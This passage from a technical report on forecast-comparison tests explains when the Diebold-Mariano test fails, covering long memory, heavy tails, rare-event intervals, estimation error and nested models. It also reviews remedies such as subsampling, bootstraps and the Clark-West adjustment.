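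The result is less clear if V allows for autocorrelation, because the shift looks like autocorrelation. With Bartlett weights and a bandwidth of 5, V rises from 2 to 5.8 and the same window gives 2.49, which is below the critical value of 3.01. A 60-month window gives 3.22, which is above its critical value of 2.78. The result therefore depends on the window length, which the researcher should fix in advance, as with the bandwidth.

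### When the differences persist

Autocorrelation-robust standard errors work well only if the correlation dies out well within the sample.

In a series with *long memory*, the autocovariance at lag j shrinks very slowly, in proportion to j^(2δ − 1), where the memory parameter δ lies between 0 and 0.5. With δ = 0.4, the autocorrelation at lag 100 is still 40% of its value at lag 1. If each value were instead half the previous one plus noise, the autocorrelation would fall below 1% of its lag-1 value by lag 8. A long-memory series can be covariance stationary, but its autocovariances add up to infinity, so V does not exist. Averages also become precise very slowly. With δ = 0.4, four times as much data reduces the standard error of the mean by only 13%, instead of the usual 50%.

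Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, worked out how long memory passes from the outcome and the forecasts to the loss differences under squared error. The difference between two squared errors can be factored:

d = (f_B − f_A)(2y − f_A − f_B)

where y is the outcome and f_A and f_B are the forecasts. If A always forecasts 2 and B always forecasts 3, then d = 2y − 5, which is exactly as persistent as the outcome. More generally, when two forecasts have different biases, the loss differences have at least as much memory as the outcome. Unbiased forecasts weaken the memory. If the outcome and both forecasts have δ = 0.4 and no common component, the loss differences have δ = 0.3, and if all three have δ = 0.25 or less, the long memory disappears.

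The test then rejects a true null hypothesis too often. In simulations by Kruse and colleagues with 50 forecasts and δ = 0.4, a nominal 5% test with normal critical values did so in about 65% of samples. Fixed-b critical values reduced this only to about 40%. The rejection rate of the usual test tends to 100% as the sample grows.

Kruse and colleagues studied two remedies that estimate δ from the slow cycles in the loss differences. The *memory and autocorrelation consistent* (MAC) statistic uses δ to rescale the mean and its standard error, and keeps normal critical values. The *extended fixed-b* test keeps the usual statistic but raises the critical value as δ increases. In the simulations, the extended fixed-b test had a size closer to 5% and the MAC test had more power, so they suggest reporting both. When there was no long memory, using these tests reduced power only slightly with 250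 forecasts.

They then reconsidered a result about the volatility of the S&P 500. Earlier studies disagreed on whether volatility forecasts improve when the model includes the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices. Across 3,883 forecasts made 22 trading days ahead, adding the VIX to a standard model reduced the mean squared error from 0.292 to 0.269. The original statistic was 2.97, above the one-sided critical value of 1.645. But the loss differences had an estimated δ of about 0.2, and the MAC statistic was between 0.93 and 1.19, depending on the bandwidth. The fixed-b statistic of 2.49 exceeded its usual critical value of 2.09 but not the extended one of 3.40.

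Across three versions of the model, only one of 21 long-memory tests rejected equal accuracy. With QLIKE, a loss function that penalises underestimates of volatility more heavily than overestimates, 8 of 21 did, so the evidence for the VIX depends partly on the loss function. Some differences remain significant under long-memory tests. Separating sudden price jumps from ordinary volatility improved forecasts one and five days ahead, and both long-memory tests rejected equal accuracy under squared error.

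Economic samples are usually much shorter. Coroneo and Iacone, in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, argue that persistence relative to sample length is what matters there. They simulated an outcome that is the sum of a constant, a persistent variable x and noise. One forecaster uses x but omits the constant, and the other uses the constant but omits x. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level for 50 forecasts, using Bartlett weights with a bandwidth of 7 and fixed-b critical values. In the last column, the first forecaster's expected squared error is lower by 1.

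| Correlation of x with its previous value | Forecasts equally accurate | First forecaster better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.8 | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| 0.95 | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| 0.99 | 71.0% | 70.6% |

As persistence increases, the test first loses its power and then begins to reject true null hypotheses. At a persistence of 0.8, it rejects less often when one forecaster is better than when the two are equally good. Part of the loss of power occurs simply because x varies more as it becomes more persistent, which makes the losses noisier and a gap of 1 smaller relative to the noise.

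A poor benchmark can therefore be harder to beat than a good one. Coroneo and Iacone compared forecasts of euro-area inflation from a simple autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent value, with a constant forecast of 2%. Over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020, the mean squared error one quarter ahead was 0.135 for the autoregression and 1.418 for the constant. The autoregression's losses had almost no autocorrelation, but the constant forecast's losses had a correlation of 0.86 from one quarter to the next. Because only the constant forecast had persistent losses, subtracting one set of losses from the other did not cancel the persistence, and the loss differences also had a correlation of 0.86.

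Despite the tenfold gap, the weighted periodogram test rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level with three cycles but not with one or two. Against a ten-year rolling average of inflation, whose mean squared error was 0.970, it did not reject with one, two or three cycles. It did reject with more cycles, but Coroneo and Iacone discount those results because the test rejects too often when the loss differences are so persistent. In the simulation at 0.95, it rejected a true null hypothesis in 55.8% of samples with 13 cycles and in 18.4% with one.

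They propose running a unit-root test on the loss differences as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for the Diebold-Mariano test. If it does not reject a unit root, the researcher should distrust the Diebold-Mariano result in either direction. Failing to reject does not prove that there is a unit root, since such tests have little power with 44 quarters of data. The paper's authors also do not think the long-memory corrections suit samples this short, noting that the volatility study had 4,883 daily observations. For the euro area, the plot and the size of the gap are better evidence than the p-value, and it would be a mistake to conclude that always forecasting 2% was about as accurate.

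### When a few large errors dominate

The third part of the assumption fails when extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite. In a series with *tail index* κ, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−κ), so a smaller κ means heavier tails, with more common extreme values. The variance is infinite if κ is below 2, and the mean is infinite or does not exist if κ is below 1.

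Squaring an error halves its tail index κ. The square exceeds x only when the error exceeds √x in size, and that probability falls in proportion to (√x)^(−κ) = x^(−κ/2). An error with κ = 3 has a finite variance, but its square has an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance.

The difference between two squared errors does not always have tails this heavy. In the factored formula above, d has tails no heavier than those of the errors if the gap between the forecasts stays bounded. The danger is greatest when the forecasts also move far apart in extreme periods.

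Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that when the loss differences have infinite variance, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is not normally distributed, even in very large samples. They simulated autocorrelated loss differences with a true mean of zero. In one set, extremes were equally likely in both directions, and in the other, about 90% of them were positive. The table gives the rejection rates of a nominal 5% test.

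| Tail index | Symmetric, 1,000 forecasts | Skewed, 1,000 forecasts | Skewed, 100,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The 70% rate thus requires both very heavy tails and strong skewness. When the tails are skewed, most samples contain too few of the rare large positive values that bring the true mean up to zero, so the sample mean is negative and the estimated variance is too small. More data does not help much because even larger values remain unobserved.

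Their remedy, *subsampling*, takes the critical values from the data:

1. Divide the sum of the loss differences by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Compute the same statistic on every run of b consecutive observations, where b is 1.5√T, rounded down.
3. Reject equal accuracy if the full-sample statistic lies outside the middle 95% of the values from the runs.

Subsampling works without knowing the tail index κ, because the ratio's numerator and denominator grow at the same rate whatever κ is. For skewed tails with an index of 1.5, it rejected a true null hypothesis in 8.3% of samples of 1,000 forecasts and 4.9% of samples of 100,000. In the worst case, an index of 1.1, the rates were 50.4% and 15.1%.

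Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting the daily risk of the South Korean won against the dollar. Each method forecast a value-at-risk, the return that the next day's return should fall below only 5% of the time. Over 6,333 days between 2000 and 2025, the usual test favoured one method, based on a GARCH model, over all nine others. In a GARCH model, large returns raise the forecast of volatility for the following days. With subsampling, the test no longer rejected equal accuracy between the GARCH-based method and any of the three simplest methods, which use only the returns in a recent window of 125, 250 or 500 days. In the comparison with the 500-day window, the usual statistic was 3.76, above its critical value of 1.96, while the subsampling statistic was 5.23, between its critical values of −2.09 and 6.29.

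The loss differences in that comparison had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and about 86% of the most extreme ones were positive. The simulations suggest that the usual test rejects too often in such a case. The new result does not show that the simple methods are as good, because the runs in step 2 keep their own means, so a real difference also shifts the critical values and makes rejection harder. Subsampling still rejected equal accuracy between the GARCH-based method and three more elaborate competitors.

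If κ is below 1, the expected loss is infinite and "equal expected loss" has no clear meaning. Stock returns have a tail index of about 3, so a volatility measure built from squared returns has an index of about 1.5, and the squared errors of volatility forecasts may have an index of 0.75. In simulations of such cases, the usual test's rejection rate was below its nominal level at every sample size. A researcher who expects tails this heavy should choose a loss function that grows more slowly than squared error.

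### Forecasts of rare events

The test can also fail for forecasts of rare events, even when the loss differences meet every condition above. Coelho's *Comparing tail forecasts* (October 2026) studies prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The usual loss function for a 99% interval is its width plus 200 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

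Suppose A's interval runs from −2 to 2 and B's from −3 to 3. Whenever the outcome falls inside both, the loss difference is 4 − 6 = −2, which is known in advance. If the outcome is 2.5, A's loss is 4 + 200 × 0.5 = 104 and B's is still 6, so the loss difference is 98. One such miss offsets 49 days on which the outcome falls inside both intervals. Only the misses provide information about which interval is better, so the effective sample size is the number of misses.

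A correct 99% interval has on average 2.5 misses in 250 days, and in about 8% of such periods it has none. If neither interval has a miss, the loss difference in this example is −2 every day, so its estimated variance is zero and the test strongly favours the narrower interval, even if the wider one is better.

Coelho simulated pairs of intervals with equal expected loss, using both normal outcomes and outcomes with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). A two-sided 5% test should favour the narrower interval in 2.5% of samples. For 99% intervals the rates were:

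| Forecasts | Misses, normal | Favours narrower, normal | Misses, heavy tails | Favours narrower, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 4 | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 4.3% | 16 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 115 | 3.5% | 63 | 5.2% |

With 250 forecasts, the test favoured the wider interval in at most 0.3% of samples. Across all the coverage levels in the study, it favoured the narrower interval more than 5% of the time whenever the expected number of misses was below 25. With heavy-tailed outcomes, this also happened in some cases with 31 to 63 misses.

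The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction and the weighted periodogram changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both correct the variance estimate, but the problem is that the loss differences are skewed, with many small ones in one direction and a few large ones in the other. A bootstrap-t test handles this better. It draws many new samples from the observed loss differences, with replacement, and takes critical values from the skewed distribution of the statistic across those samples. It favoured the narrower interval in 0.8% of the smallest normal samples, 6.4% of the smallest heavy-tailed ones and no more than 3.6% of the others. When the loss differences are autocorrelated, the researcher should resample blocks of consecutive days.

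Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, any reliable test needs a certain number of misses, however rare misses are. Moving from 95% to 99% intervals therefore requires roughly five times as many observations. He also constructs a *confidence sequence*, a range for the average loss difference that stays valid however often the researcher checks it, but it needs two to three times as many observations as the Diebold-Mariano test for the same power.

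The same bias appears in financial data. Coelho compared six models on seven stock indices, using forecasts of value-at-risk together with expected shortfall, the average return on days worse than the value-at-risk. At the 2.5% level, 73% of the significant results in 250-day windows favoured the less cautious model, the one that predicted smaller losses. Of these results, 18.4% contradicted the models' ranking on all days outside the window, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model. This gap of 11.5 points has a wide 95% interval, from 1.7 to 19.7, because the windows overlap and share the same returns. With bootstrap critical values, the share of significant results favouring the less cautious model fell to 51%.

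A tiny probability of an enormous loss can reverse the ranking of two expected shortfall forecasts while leaving almost every sample unchanged. So without an assumption about how large losses can be, no test can reliably show that the less cautious forecast is better.

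## Forecasts from models with estimated parameters

The Diebold-Mariano test takes the forecasts as given. When the forecasts come from two fitted models, the average loss difference also depends on the data in the estimation window, because different data would have produced different parameter estimates. The ordinary standard error measures only how much the loss differences vary around their average, so it can miss the variation that comes from estimating the parameters.

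Suppose a model is estimated on a fixed window, quarters 1 to 80, and its coefficient comes out too high by chance. That error affects all 40 forecasts for quarters 81 to 120 and shifts their average loss. The loss differences do not look much noisier, because they all shift together. Scoring 400 quarters instead of 40 would not average out the error, since every forecast would use the same coefficient.

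Someone comparing models at their ideal parameter values has to treat this error as noise, and the standard error must allow for it.

### West's extra variance

West worked out the correct variance for comparing models in 1996. With a fixed window and one estimated parameter, the argument has three steps:

1. An estimation error of size e changes the expected loss difference by about F × e, where F is the slope of the expected loss difference at the ideal parameter value.
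2. With R observations in the window, the estimation error has a variance of about W/R, where W depends on how noisy the data are. It therefore adds F²W/R to the variance of the average loss difference.
3. The ordinary variance of the average over T forecasts is V/T. The sum of the two is [V + (T/R) × F²W] / T.

So V + (T/R) × F²W must replace V in the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Suppose V and F²W are both 4. With 80 quarters for estimation and 40 for scoring, T/R is 0.5 and the corrected variance is 6. The ordinary standard error is then too small, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis in about 11% of samples. With 240 quarters for scoring and still 80 for estimation, T/R is 3, the corrected variance is 16 and the rejection rate is about 33%.

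Rolling and expanding windows re-estimate the parameter, so the estimation errors partly average out. But a quarter that first serves for scoring later enters the estimation window, which makes the loss differences and the estimation errors correlated. The general formula is

V + λ₁ × 2FC + λ₂ × F²W

where C is the long-run covariance between the loss differences and the estimation noise. Clark and McCracken list the weights, which depend on the window and on the ratio π = T/R.

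| Window | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₂ at π = 0.5 | λ₂ at π = 1 | λ₂ at π = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | π | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Expanding | 1 − ln(1 + π)/π | 2[1 − ln(1 + π)/π] | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Rolling, π ≤ 1 | π/2 | π − π²/3 | 0.42 | 0.67 | – |
| Rolling, π > 1 | 1 − 1/(2π) | 1 − 1/(3π) | – | – | 0.89 |

The extra terms vanish in three cases, and the ordinary standard error is then correct in large samples:

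- *The scoring period is short relative to the estimation window.* Both weights are close to zero when T/R is.
- *The slope F is zero.* This happens when the researcher fits and scores the models with the same loss function, such as least squares and squared error. The ideal parameter value then minimises the expected loss, and the slope at a minimum is zero.
- *The two extra terms cancel.* Under an expanding window λ₂ is twice λ₁, so the terms add up to zero if FC = −F²W.

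The second case is common in practice. In simulations, Demetrescu and colleagues compared two equally good models, each with one predictor, using squared-error loss. When they estimated the models by least squares, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected in 4 to 7% of samples at a nominal level of 5%.

They then used instrumental variables, a method for estimating a coefficient when the predictor is correlated with the model's error. This method does not minimize squared error. In their design it recovers a coefficient of 1, but a coefficient of 2 would forecast best, so the slope F is far from zero. With 500 observations for estimation and 50 for scoring, the test now rejected in 15% of samples. With 50 for estimation and 300 for scoring, it rejected in 45%. When they replaced the estimates with the true coefficients, the rate fell back to between 5 and 7%.

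Data revisions can bring the extra terms back even with least squares and squared error. If early figures contain measurement error that later revisions remove, the data used to estimate the models differ systematically from the data used to score the forecasts. Clark and McCracken found that estimation error then contributes to the variance. Estimation error does not contribute if the early figures were efficient estimates and the revisions reflect only new information.

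### Why nested models break the test

West's formula requires the variance to be positive. This fails when the models are nested and the smaller one is true, as the inflation-target example shows. The small model forecasts zero and the large one forecasts m, the average miss over the last R quarters. If the outcome is y, the loss difference under squared error is

d = y² − (y − m)² = 2ym − m²

Suppose the true average miss is zero.

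1. At their ideal parameter values, both models then forecast zero every quarter.
2. The two forecasts have the same error, so every loss difference is exactly zero. V is zero, and so are F and C.
3. In practice m is an estimate and differs from zero, by about 0.1 with 100 quarters and 0.01 with 10,000 (for noise with a variance of 1). The loss differences therefore shrink as the window grows.
4. The average loss difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and at the same speed. Their ratio has a limiting distribution, but it is not normal, because the wandering estimate m affects the numerator and the denominator together.

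The formula for d also shows the direction of the error in normal critical values. The term 2ym is zero on average, because m does not help predict the next outcome. The term −m² is always negative and averages −1/R. The average loss difference has a standard error of about 2/√(RT), so its distribution is centred about ½√(T/R) standard errors below zero. This shift is half a standard error when T equals R and one standard error when T is four times R. Each additional useless predictor moves the centre further down.

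The statistic is therefore seldom large enough to favour the large model, and a researcher who uses 1.645 or 1.96 will reject the small model too rarely. In Clark and McCracken's simulations with useless extra predictors, a one-sided 10% test with normal critical values had a median rejection rate of 2%. It rejected too often only in a few cases with very few forecasts.

### Critical values for nested models

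Clark and McCracken (in 2001) and McCracken (in 2007) derived the correct distributions. They showed that although the average loss difference tends to zero, the *sum* of the loss differences does not, so it can serve as a test statistic. The simplest version is

MSE-F = (sum of the loss differences) / (mean squared error of the large model)

If 40 forecasts have a mean squared error of 1.05 for the small model and 1.00 for the large one, MSE-F is 40 × 0.05 / 1.00 = 2. The same theory gives critical values for the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic, which this literature calls MSE-t. It also covers two *encompassing* statistics, which test whether the large model's forecast contains useful information that the small model's lacks. They replace the loss difference with e_S(e_S − e_L), where e_S and e_L are the small and large models' errors.

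All four distributions are functions of Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Published tables of critical values apply only if the models are correctly specified and their errors are uncorrelated with constant variance. For other cases Clark and McCracken recommend a bootstrap. For one-step forecasts it works as follows:

1. Fit the small model to the whole sample and keep its fitted values. Fit the large model and keep its residuals.
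2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and add the result to the small model's fitted value. In this artificial series the extra predictors are useless.
3. Run the whole pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation on the artificial series and compute the test statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. At the 5% level, reject the small model if the actual statistic is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.

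The test is one-sided because a significantly negative statistic would not be evidence against the small model. In the simulations with useless predictors, the bootstrap test rejected in 9.4 to 12.6% of samples at a nominal level of 10%.

### The Clark-West adjustment

A simpler remedy removes the downward shift from the loss differences. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, proposed it for a small model that always forecasts zero. Since the shift comes from −m², they add m² back. Their 2007 paper extended the idea to any nested pair by adding the squared gap between the two forecasts:

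adjusted d = d + (f_S − f_L)²

where f_S and f_L are the forecasts of the small and the large model. For example, if the small model forecasts 0, the large one forecasts 0.5 and the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or −1, d is 0.75 or −1.25 (−0.25 on average), while the adjusted d is 1 or −1 (zero on average).

The researcher then divides the average adjusted d by its standard error and compares the result with the one-sided normal critical value, 1.645 at the 5% level. The adjusted d equals 2e_S(e_S − e_L), twice the term in the encompassing statistics. The Clark-West statistic is therefore the same as the t-version of the encompassing test, but uses simpler critical values.

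In Clark and West's simulations, their test rejected a true null hypothesis in about 7 to 9% of samples at a nominal level of 10%, while the unadjusted statistic usually did so in less than 2%. In one design, with a window of 120 months, 144 forecasts and a useless predictor as persistent as an interest rate, the large model had the higher mean squared error in 90.3% of samples, although the two models would have been equally accurate with their ideal parameter values.

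Clark and West also used the adjustment to test whether interest-rate differences between countries help predict monthly changes in the dollar's exchange rate. The interest-rate model had a lower mean squared error than the no-change forecast for the Canadian dollar, but a higher one for the yen, pound and Swiss franc. After the adjustment, the test rejected the no-change model at the 5% level for the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc.

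The result for the Swiss franc is evidence that interest rates contain some information about the franc. This is compatible with the raw comparison, which measures how accurate the forecasts were. The result does not show that estimating the model from ten years of data gives better forecasts than assuming no change, and over this period the estimated model forecast worse. Papers that report a significant Clark-West statistic as a forecasting success mistake evidence about the model for evidence that forecasts from its estimated version are more accurate.

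### Keeping the estimation error

Giacomini and White (journal version 2006) compare methods, so their null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero when the parameters are estimated from a window of a given length. In the inflation-target example, this hypothesis holds when the true average miss is 0.1 and the window is 100 quarters long.

West lets both the estimation window and the number of forecasts grow without limit, so the estimates converge to their ideal values. Giacomini and White instead let only the number of forecasts grow and keep the window length R finite, so the estimation error never disappears and V stays positive even if the models are nested. With a rolling window, the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic is then approximately normal for nearly any estimator, and the data need not be stationary.

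The statistic is the same as before, but a rejection supports a different conclusion. The approach excludes expanding windows, in which the estimates do converge, and it assumes that R is small relative to T, which is not true in many applications.

Clark and McCracken developed a second bootstrap for this null hypothesis, which also allows expanding windows. It changes step 1 of the procedure above by generating the artificial series from the large model, with the extra coefficients shrunk to the size at which including them neither helps nor hurts on average. They compared both bootstraps with normal critical values in a one-sided test at a nominal level of 10%, using simulated inflation data, a 100-observation rolling window and one extra predictor.

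| Extra predictor | Forecasts | Bootstrap for models | Bootstrap for methods | Normal critical values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 100 | 10.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Useless | 300 | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Just worth estimating | 100 | 28.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Just worth estimating | 300 | 49.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |

When the predictor's effect is just large enough to offset the error from estimating it, the two methods are equally accurate but the large model is closer to the truth. The bootstrap for models should therefore reject, and the bootstrap for methods rejects at about its nominal rate. Normal critical values should also give a 10% rejection rate in the last two rows, and Giacomini and White's theory implies that the rate should get closer to 10% as the number of forecasts grows. Instead the rate fell, and it was still only 5.2% with 2,000 forecasts.

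The test with normal critical values is thus conservative about favouring the large model. In another experiment, where the predictor was clearly useful, it rejected in 67% of samples with 300 forecasts, against 98% for the bootstrap for models. In a software forum post about *DMARIANO*, a procedure that computes the test, Todd Clark wrote that if a Diebold-Mariano test on short-horizon forecasts rejects a small model in favour of a larger one, that is a good sign that the larger one really forecasts better.

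### The conditional test

Two methods can be equally accurate on average even if one is predictably better at certain times. Giacomini and White's conditional test has a stricter null hypothesis, that the expected loss difference is zero given everything known when the forecast is made. Under this hypothesis, no variable known at that time can predict the loss difference.

The researcher chooses some variables, usually a constant and the latest loss difference, and multiplies each by the loss difference that follows. Under the null hypothesis, all these products have a mean of zero. A Wald statistic tests them together by combining the squared means, allowing for their variances and covariances. With two variables, the 5% critical value is 5.99, from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

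Suppose 100 one-step loss differences have a mean of 0.1, and the products of consecutive differences have a mean of 0.3. If both series have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the Wald statistic is 100 × (0.1² + 0.3²) = 10, so the test rejects. The usual statistic is only 1.0. Neither method is clearly better on average, but the one that did better on the last forecast tends to do better on the next, so a forecaster could gain by switching between them.

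Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that this null hypothesis can hardly ever be true. Under squared error, the loss difference is (f_B − f_A)(2y − f_A − f_B). Both forecasts are known in advance, so its expected value is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. If one bank forecasts inflation of 2% and another 3%, expected inflation has to be exactly 2.5%, and it has to match the midpoint of the two forecasts every month. When the forecasts come from estimated models, the null hypothesis also requires the outcome to depend on the models' past estimation errors.

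McCracken replied with an example in which the null hypothesis holds, in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (December 2020). One method always forecasts zero, the other forecasts the average of the last R observations, and the expected outcome is always halfway between the two forecasts. The example only partly answers the criticism, because the null hypothesis fails if the forecaster picks a window length other than the R built into the data. McCracken also points out that one bank cannot be conditionally as accurate as each of two others unless those two always issue the same forecast.

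Testing a null hypothesis that is almost certainly false can still be useful if the test reliably detects departures from it, but in McCracken's simulations the tests usually did not. With 175 forecasts or fewer, the test based on the average loss difference mostly rejected a false null hypothesis in well under 25% of samples. The Wald version had similar power in most cases, and in small samples with long horizons it rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 40% of samples. A failure to reject therefore provides very little information, although a rejection can still reveal a useful pattern.

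This objection does not affect the unconditional test, which only checks whether the loss differences average zero over time. Several banks can easily be equally accurate in that sense.

### When the estimate never changes

McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) gives a counterexample to claims by Giacomini and White and by Diebold that the unconditional test statistic is asymptotically normal when the window is fixed. In the counterexample, the null hypothesis is true, but the statistic grows without limit as the number of forecasts increases, so the test eventually always rejects it.

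In the inflation-target example with a true average miss of 0.1 and a window of 100 quarters, the two methods have the same expected loss, averaged over all the histories that could have produced the estimate. But under a fixed window the forecaster estimates the average miss once, as m, and keeps that estimate. The average loss difference then converges to m(0.2 − m) rather than to zero. If m is 0.15, the large model's expected loss is 0.0075 lower in every future quarter, and if m is 0.25, it is 0.0125 higher.

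With m = 0.15, the gap is so small that the expected statistic reaches 1.96 only after about 6,100 forecasts. The problem is more serious when the estimation window is short. Demetrescu and colleagues simulated this design. With 50 observations for estimation, the nominal 5% test rejected in 9.5% of samples with 50 forecasts and in 30% with 500 forecasts. With 500 observations for estimation and 500 forecasts, it rejected in 7.2%.

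These rejections are mistakes if the test is meant to compare forecasting methods, because the methods would do equally well on average if the estimates could be drawn again. But one fitted model really is better than the other from then on, which may matter more to someone who trains a machine-learning model once and then uses it for years. A rolling window, in which new estimates keep replacing old ones, is better suited to evaluating the methods.

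### Models that may overlap

Two models can coincide at their ideal parameter values without being nested. For example, one may forecast inflation from past inflation and unemployment, the other from past inflation and oil prices. If neither unemployment nor oil prices help, both reduce to the same model, and the variance of the difference in their losses is zero at those values, as it is with nested models. The researcher can't know in advance whether this is the case, and so doesn't know which critical values to use.

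Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve this by adding artificial noise. They draw one standard normal number for each forecast and multiply it by a small factor η, which shrinks as the sample grows. The statistic is

(√T × average d + η × √T × average noise) / √(V + η² × average squared noise)

Suppose η is 0.1. If V is 4, the denominator changes from 2 to about 2.002, so the result is practically the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic. If the models overlap and V is only 0.0001, about 99% of the variance under the square root comes from the noise. The statistic is then close to the noise divided by its own standard deviation, which is normal by construction. The usual critical value of 1.96 is therefore valid in both cases and in those between.

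The method works with fixed and expanding windows, but it requires the same loss function for fitting and scoring unless the scoring period is relatively short. A data-based rule chooses η by weighing the power lost when the models differ against the size error when they overlap. In simulations by Corradi and colleagues, the method's rejection rate stayed near the nominal level, while the ordinary test rejected too rarely when the models overlapped and too often when they did not.

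The method's p-value depends on random numbers, so two researchers with the same data can get different results. Anyone using the method should fix the random seed in advance and report whether other seeds change the conclusion.

### Machine-learning forecasts

The usual reason for ignoring estimation error is that the slope F is zero, but many machine-learning methods don't guarantee this. LASSO and ridge regression, for example, minimise squared error plus a penalty for large coefficients, so their estimates do not minimise the loss that the researcher later uses for scoring.

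Escanciano and Parra (2026) study how to test predictive ability with such methods. Their main condition, according to Demetrescu and colleagues, is that the estimates converge quickly. Speed matters because, even if F is zero, an estimation error raises the expected loss by roughly its square. A least-squares estimate from 10,000 observations has an error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which raises the expected loss by about 0.0001. A slower method whose error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size has an error of about 0.1, which raises the expected loss by about 0.01. That is as large as the standard error of an average over 10,000 loss differences with a variance of 1, so it cannot be ignored.

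### A test that needs no knowledge of the models

Outsiders rarely have the information that West's correction requires. The test by Demetrescu and colleagues doesn't need it, because estimation error matters little when the scoring period is short. Like the fluctuation test, it averages the loss differences over rolling windows, but each window is a tiny part of the sample. They set the window length to 0.3 × T^0.65, rounded down, which gives 5 forecasts when T is 100 and 12 when T is 300. If the models were fitted on 100 observations, a window of 5 has a scoring-to-estimation ratio of only 0.05.

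The test takes the largest absolute window average, rescales it with constants that depend on the number of separate windows, and compares the result with a critical value from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws. The critical value is 3.66 at the 5% level. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at their ideal parameter values in every period, so the test can also reject when each model was more accurate for part of the time.

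The table gives rejection rates at a nominal 5% level in four simulated designs, with 100 observations for estimation. In the first three, the models forecast equally well at their ideal parameter values. The last is McCracken's counterexample, where the methods have equal expected loss.

| How the forecasts arose | Diebold-Mariano, 100 forecasts | New test, 100 | Diebold-Mariano, 300 | New test, 300 |
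|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Instrumental variables | 35.2% | 9.2% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| LASSO against ridge | 15.0% | 5.9% | 23.2% | 12.1% |
| Zero against a fixed average | 8.4% | 0.3% | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Estimation error still affects the new test, but much less. Its theory does not cover the nested models in the last row, where the test almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

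This test has low power when one model is better throughout. In simulations with least-squares estimates and 100 forecasts, it detected a constant advantage in 20% of samples, against 74% for the Diebold-Mariano test. It did better than the Diebold-Mariano test when the advantage was brief. With 400 forecasts and a difference only in the last tenth of the period, it detected the difference in 22% of samples, against 11% for the Diebold-Mariano test.

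Demetrescu and colleagues applied several tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with data up to February 2026. They compared its forecasts of output, inflation, unemployment and housing starts with no-change and autoregressive forecasts, at five horizons and for five vintages of the data. They also compared these two simple forecasts with each other, which gave up to 1,000 comparisons. The tests with short windows often rejected equal accuracy, while the Diebold-Mariano test mostly did not. The survey's advantage was clearest over the no-change forecast and at short horizons. It came mainly from brief periods such as the recessions around 1980 and the pandemic in 2020. In calmer times the forecasts were about equally accurate.

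Part of this evidence may reflect changing volatility. A version of the test that divides each loss difference by an estimate of its local standard deviation gave fewer small p-values. The pandemic produced very large errors, which raise the estimate of V and make every test that uses it less likely to reject. The 1,000 comparisons also overlap heavily, so many small p-values can come from the same few quarters.

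The results suggest that the survey was more accurate in a few turbulent periods, by more than chance and estimation error would easily explain. The paper's conclusion that the test identifies forecasters with superior models goes further than the results allow, because a survey forecast averages many people's judgements and may not come from a fixed model with ideal parameter values.

The following table matches the three questions from the start of the report to null hypotheses and tests.

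| Question | Null hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Were these recorded forecasts equally accurate? | The forecasts as issued have an expected loss difference of zero | Diebold-Mariano, preferably with fixed-smoothing critical values |
| Are these forecasting methods equally accurate? | The expected loss difference is zero with parameters estimated from a window of this length | Diebold-Mariano with a rolling window that is short relative to the scoring period; for nested regressions, the Clark and McCracken bootstrap for methods |
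| Does anything known today predict which method will do better? (a stricter version of the question about methods) | The expected loss difference is zero given today's information | Giacomini and White's conditional test |
| Are these models equally accurate at their ideal parameter values? | The expected loss difference is zero at the ideal values | *Non-nested:* Diebold-Mariano, with West's variance unless the extra terms vanish. *Nested:* the Clark and McCracken bootstrap for models, or the Clark and West adjustment. *Possibly overlapping:* the Corradi and colleagues test. *Models unknown:* the Demetrescu and colleagues test |

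## Whether to hold out data at all: Diebold's reassessment and the replies

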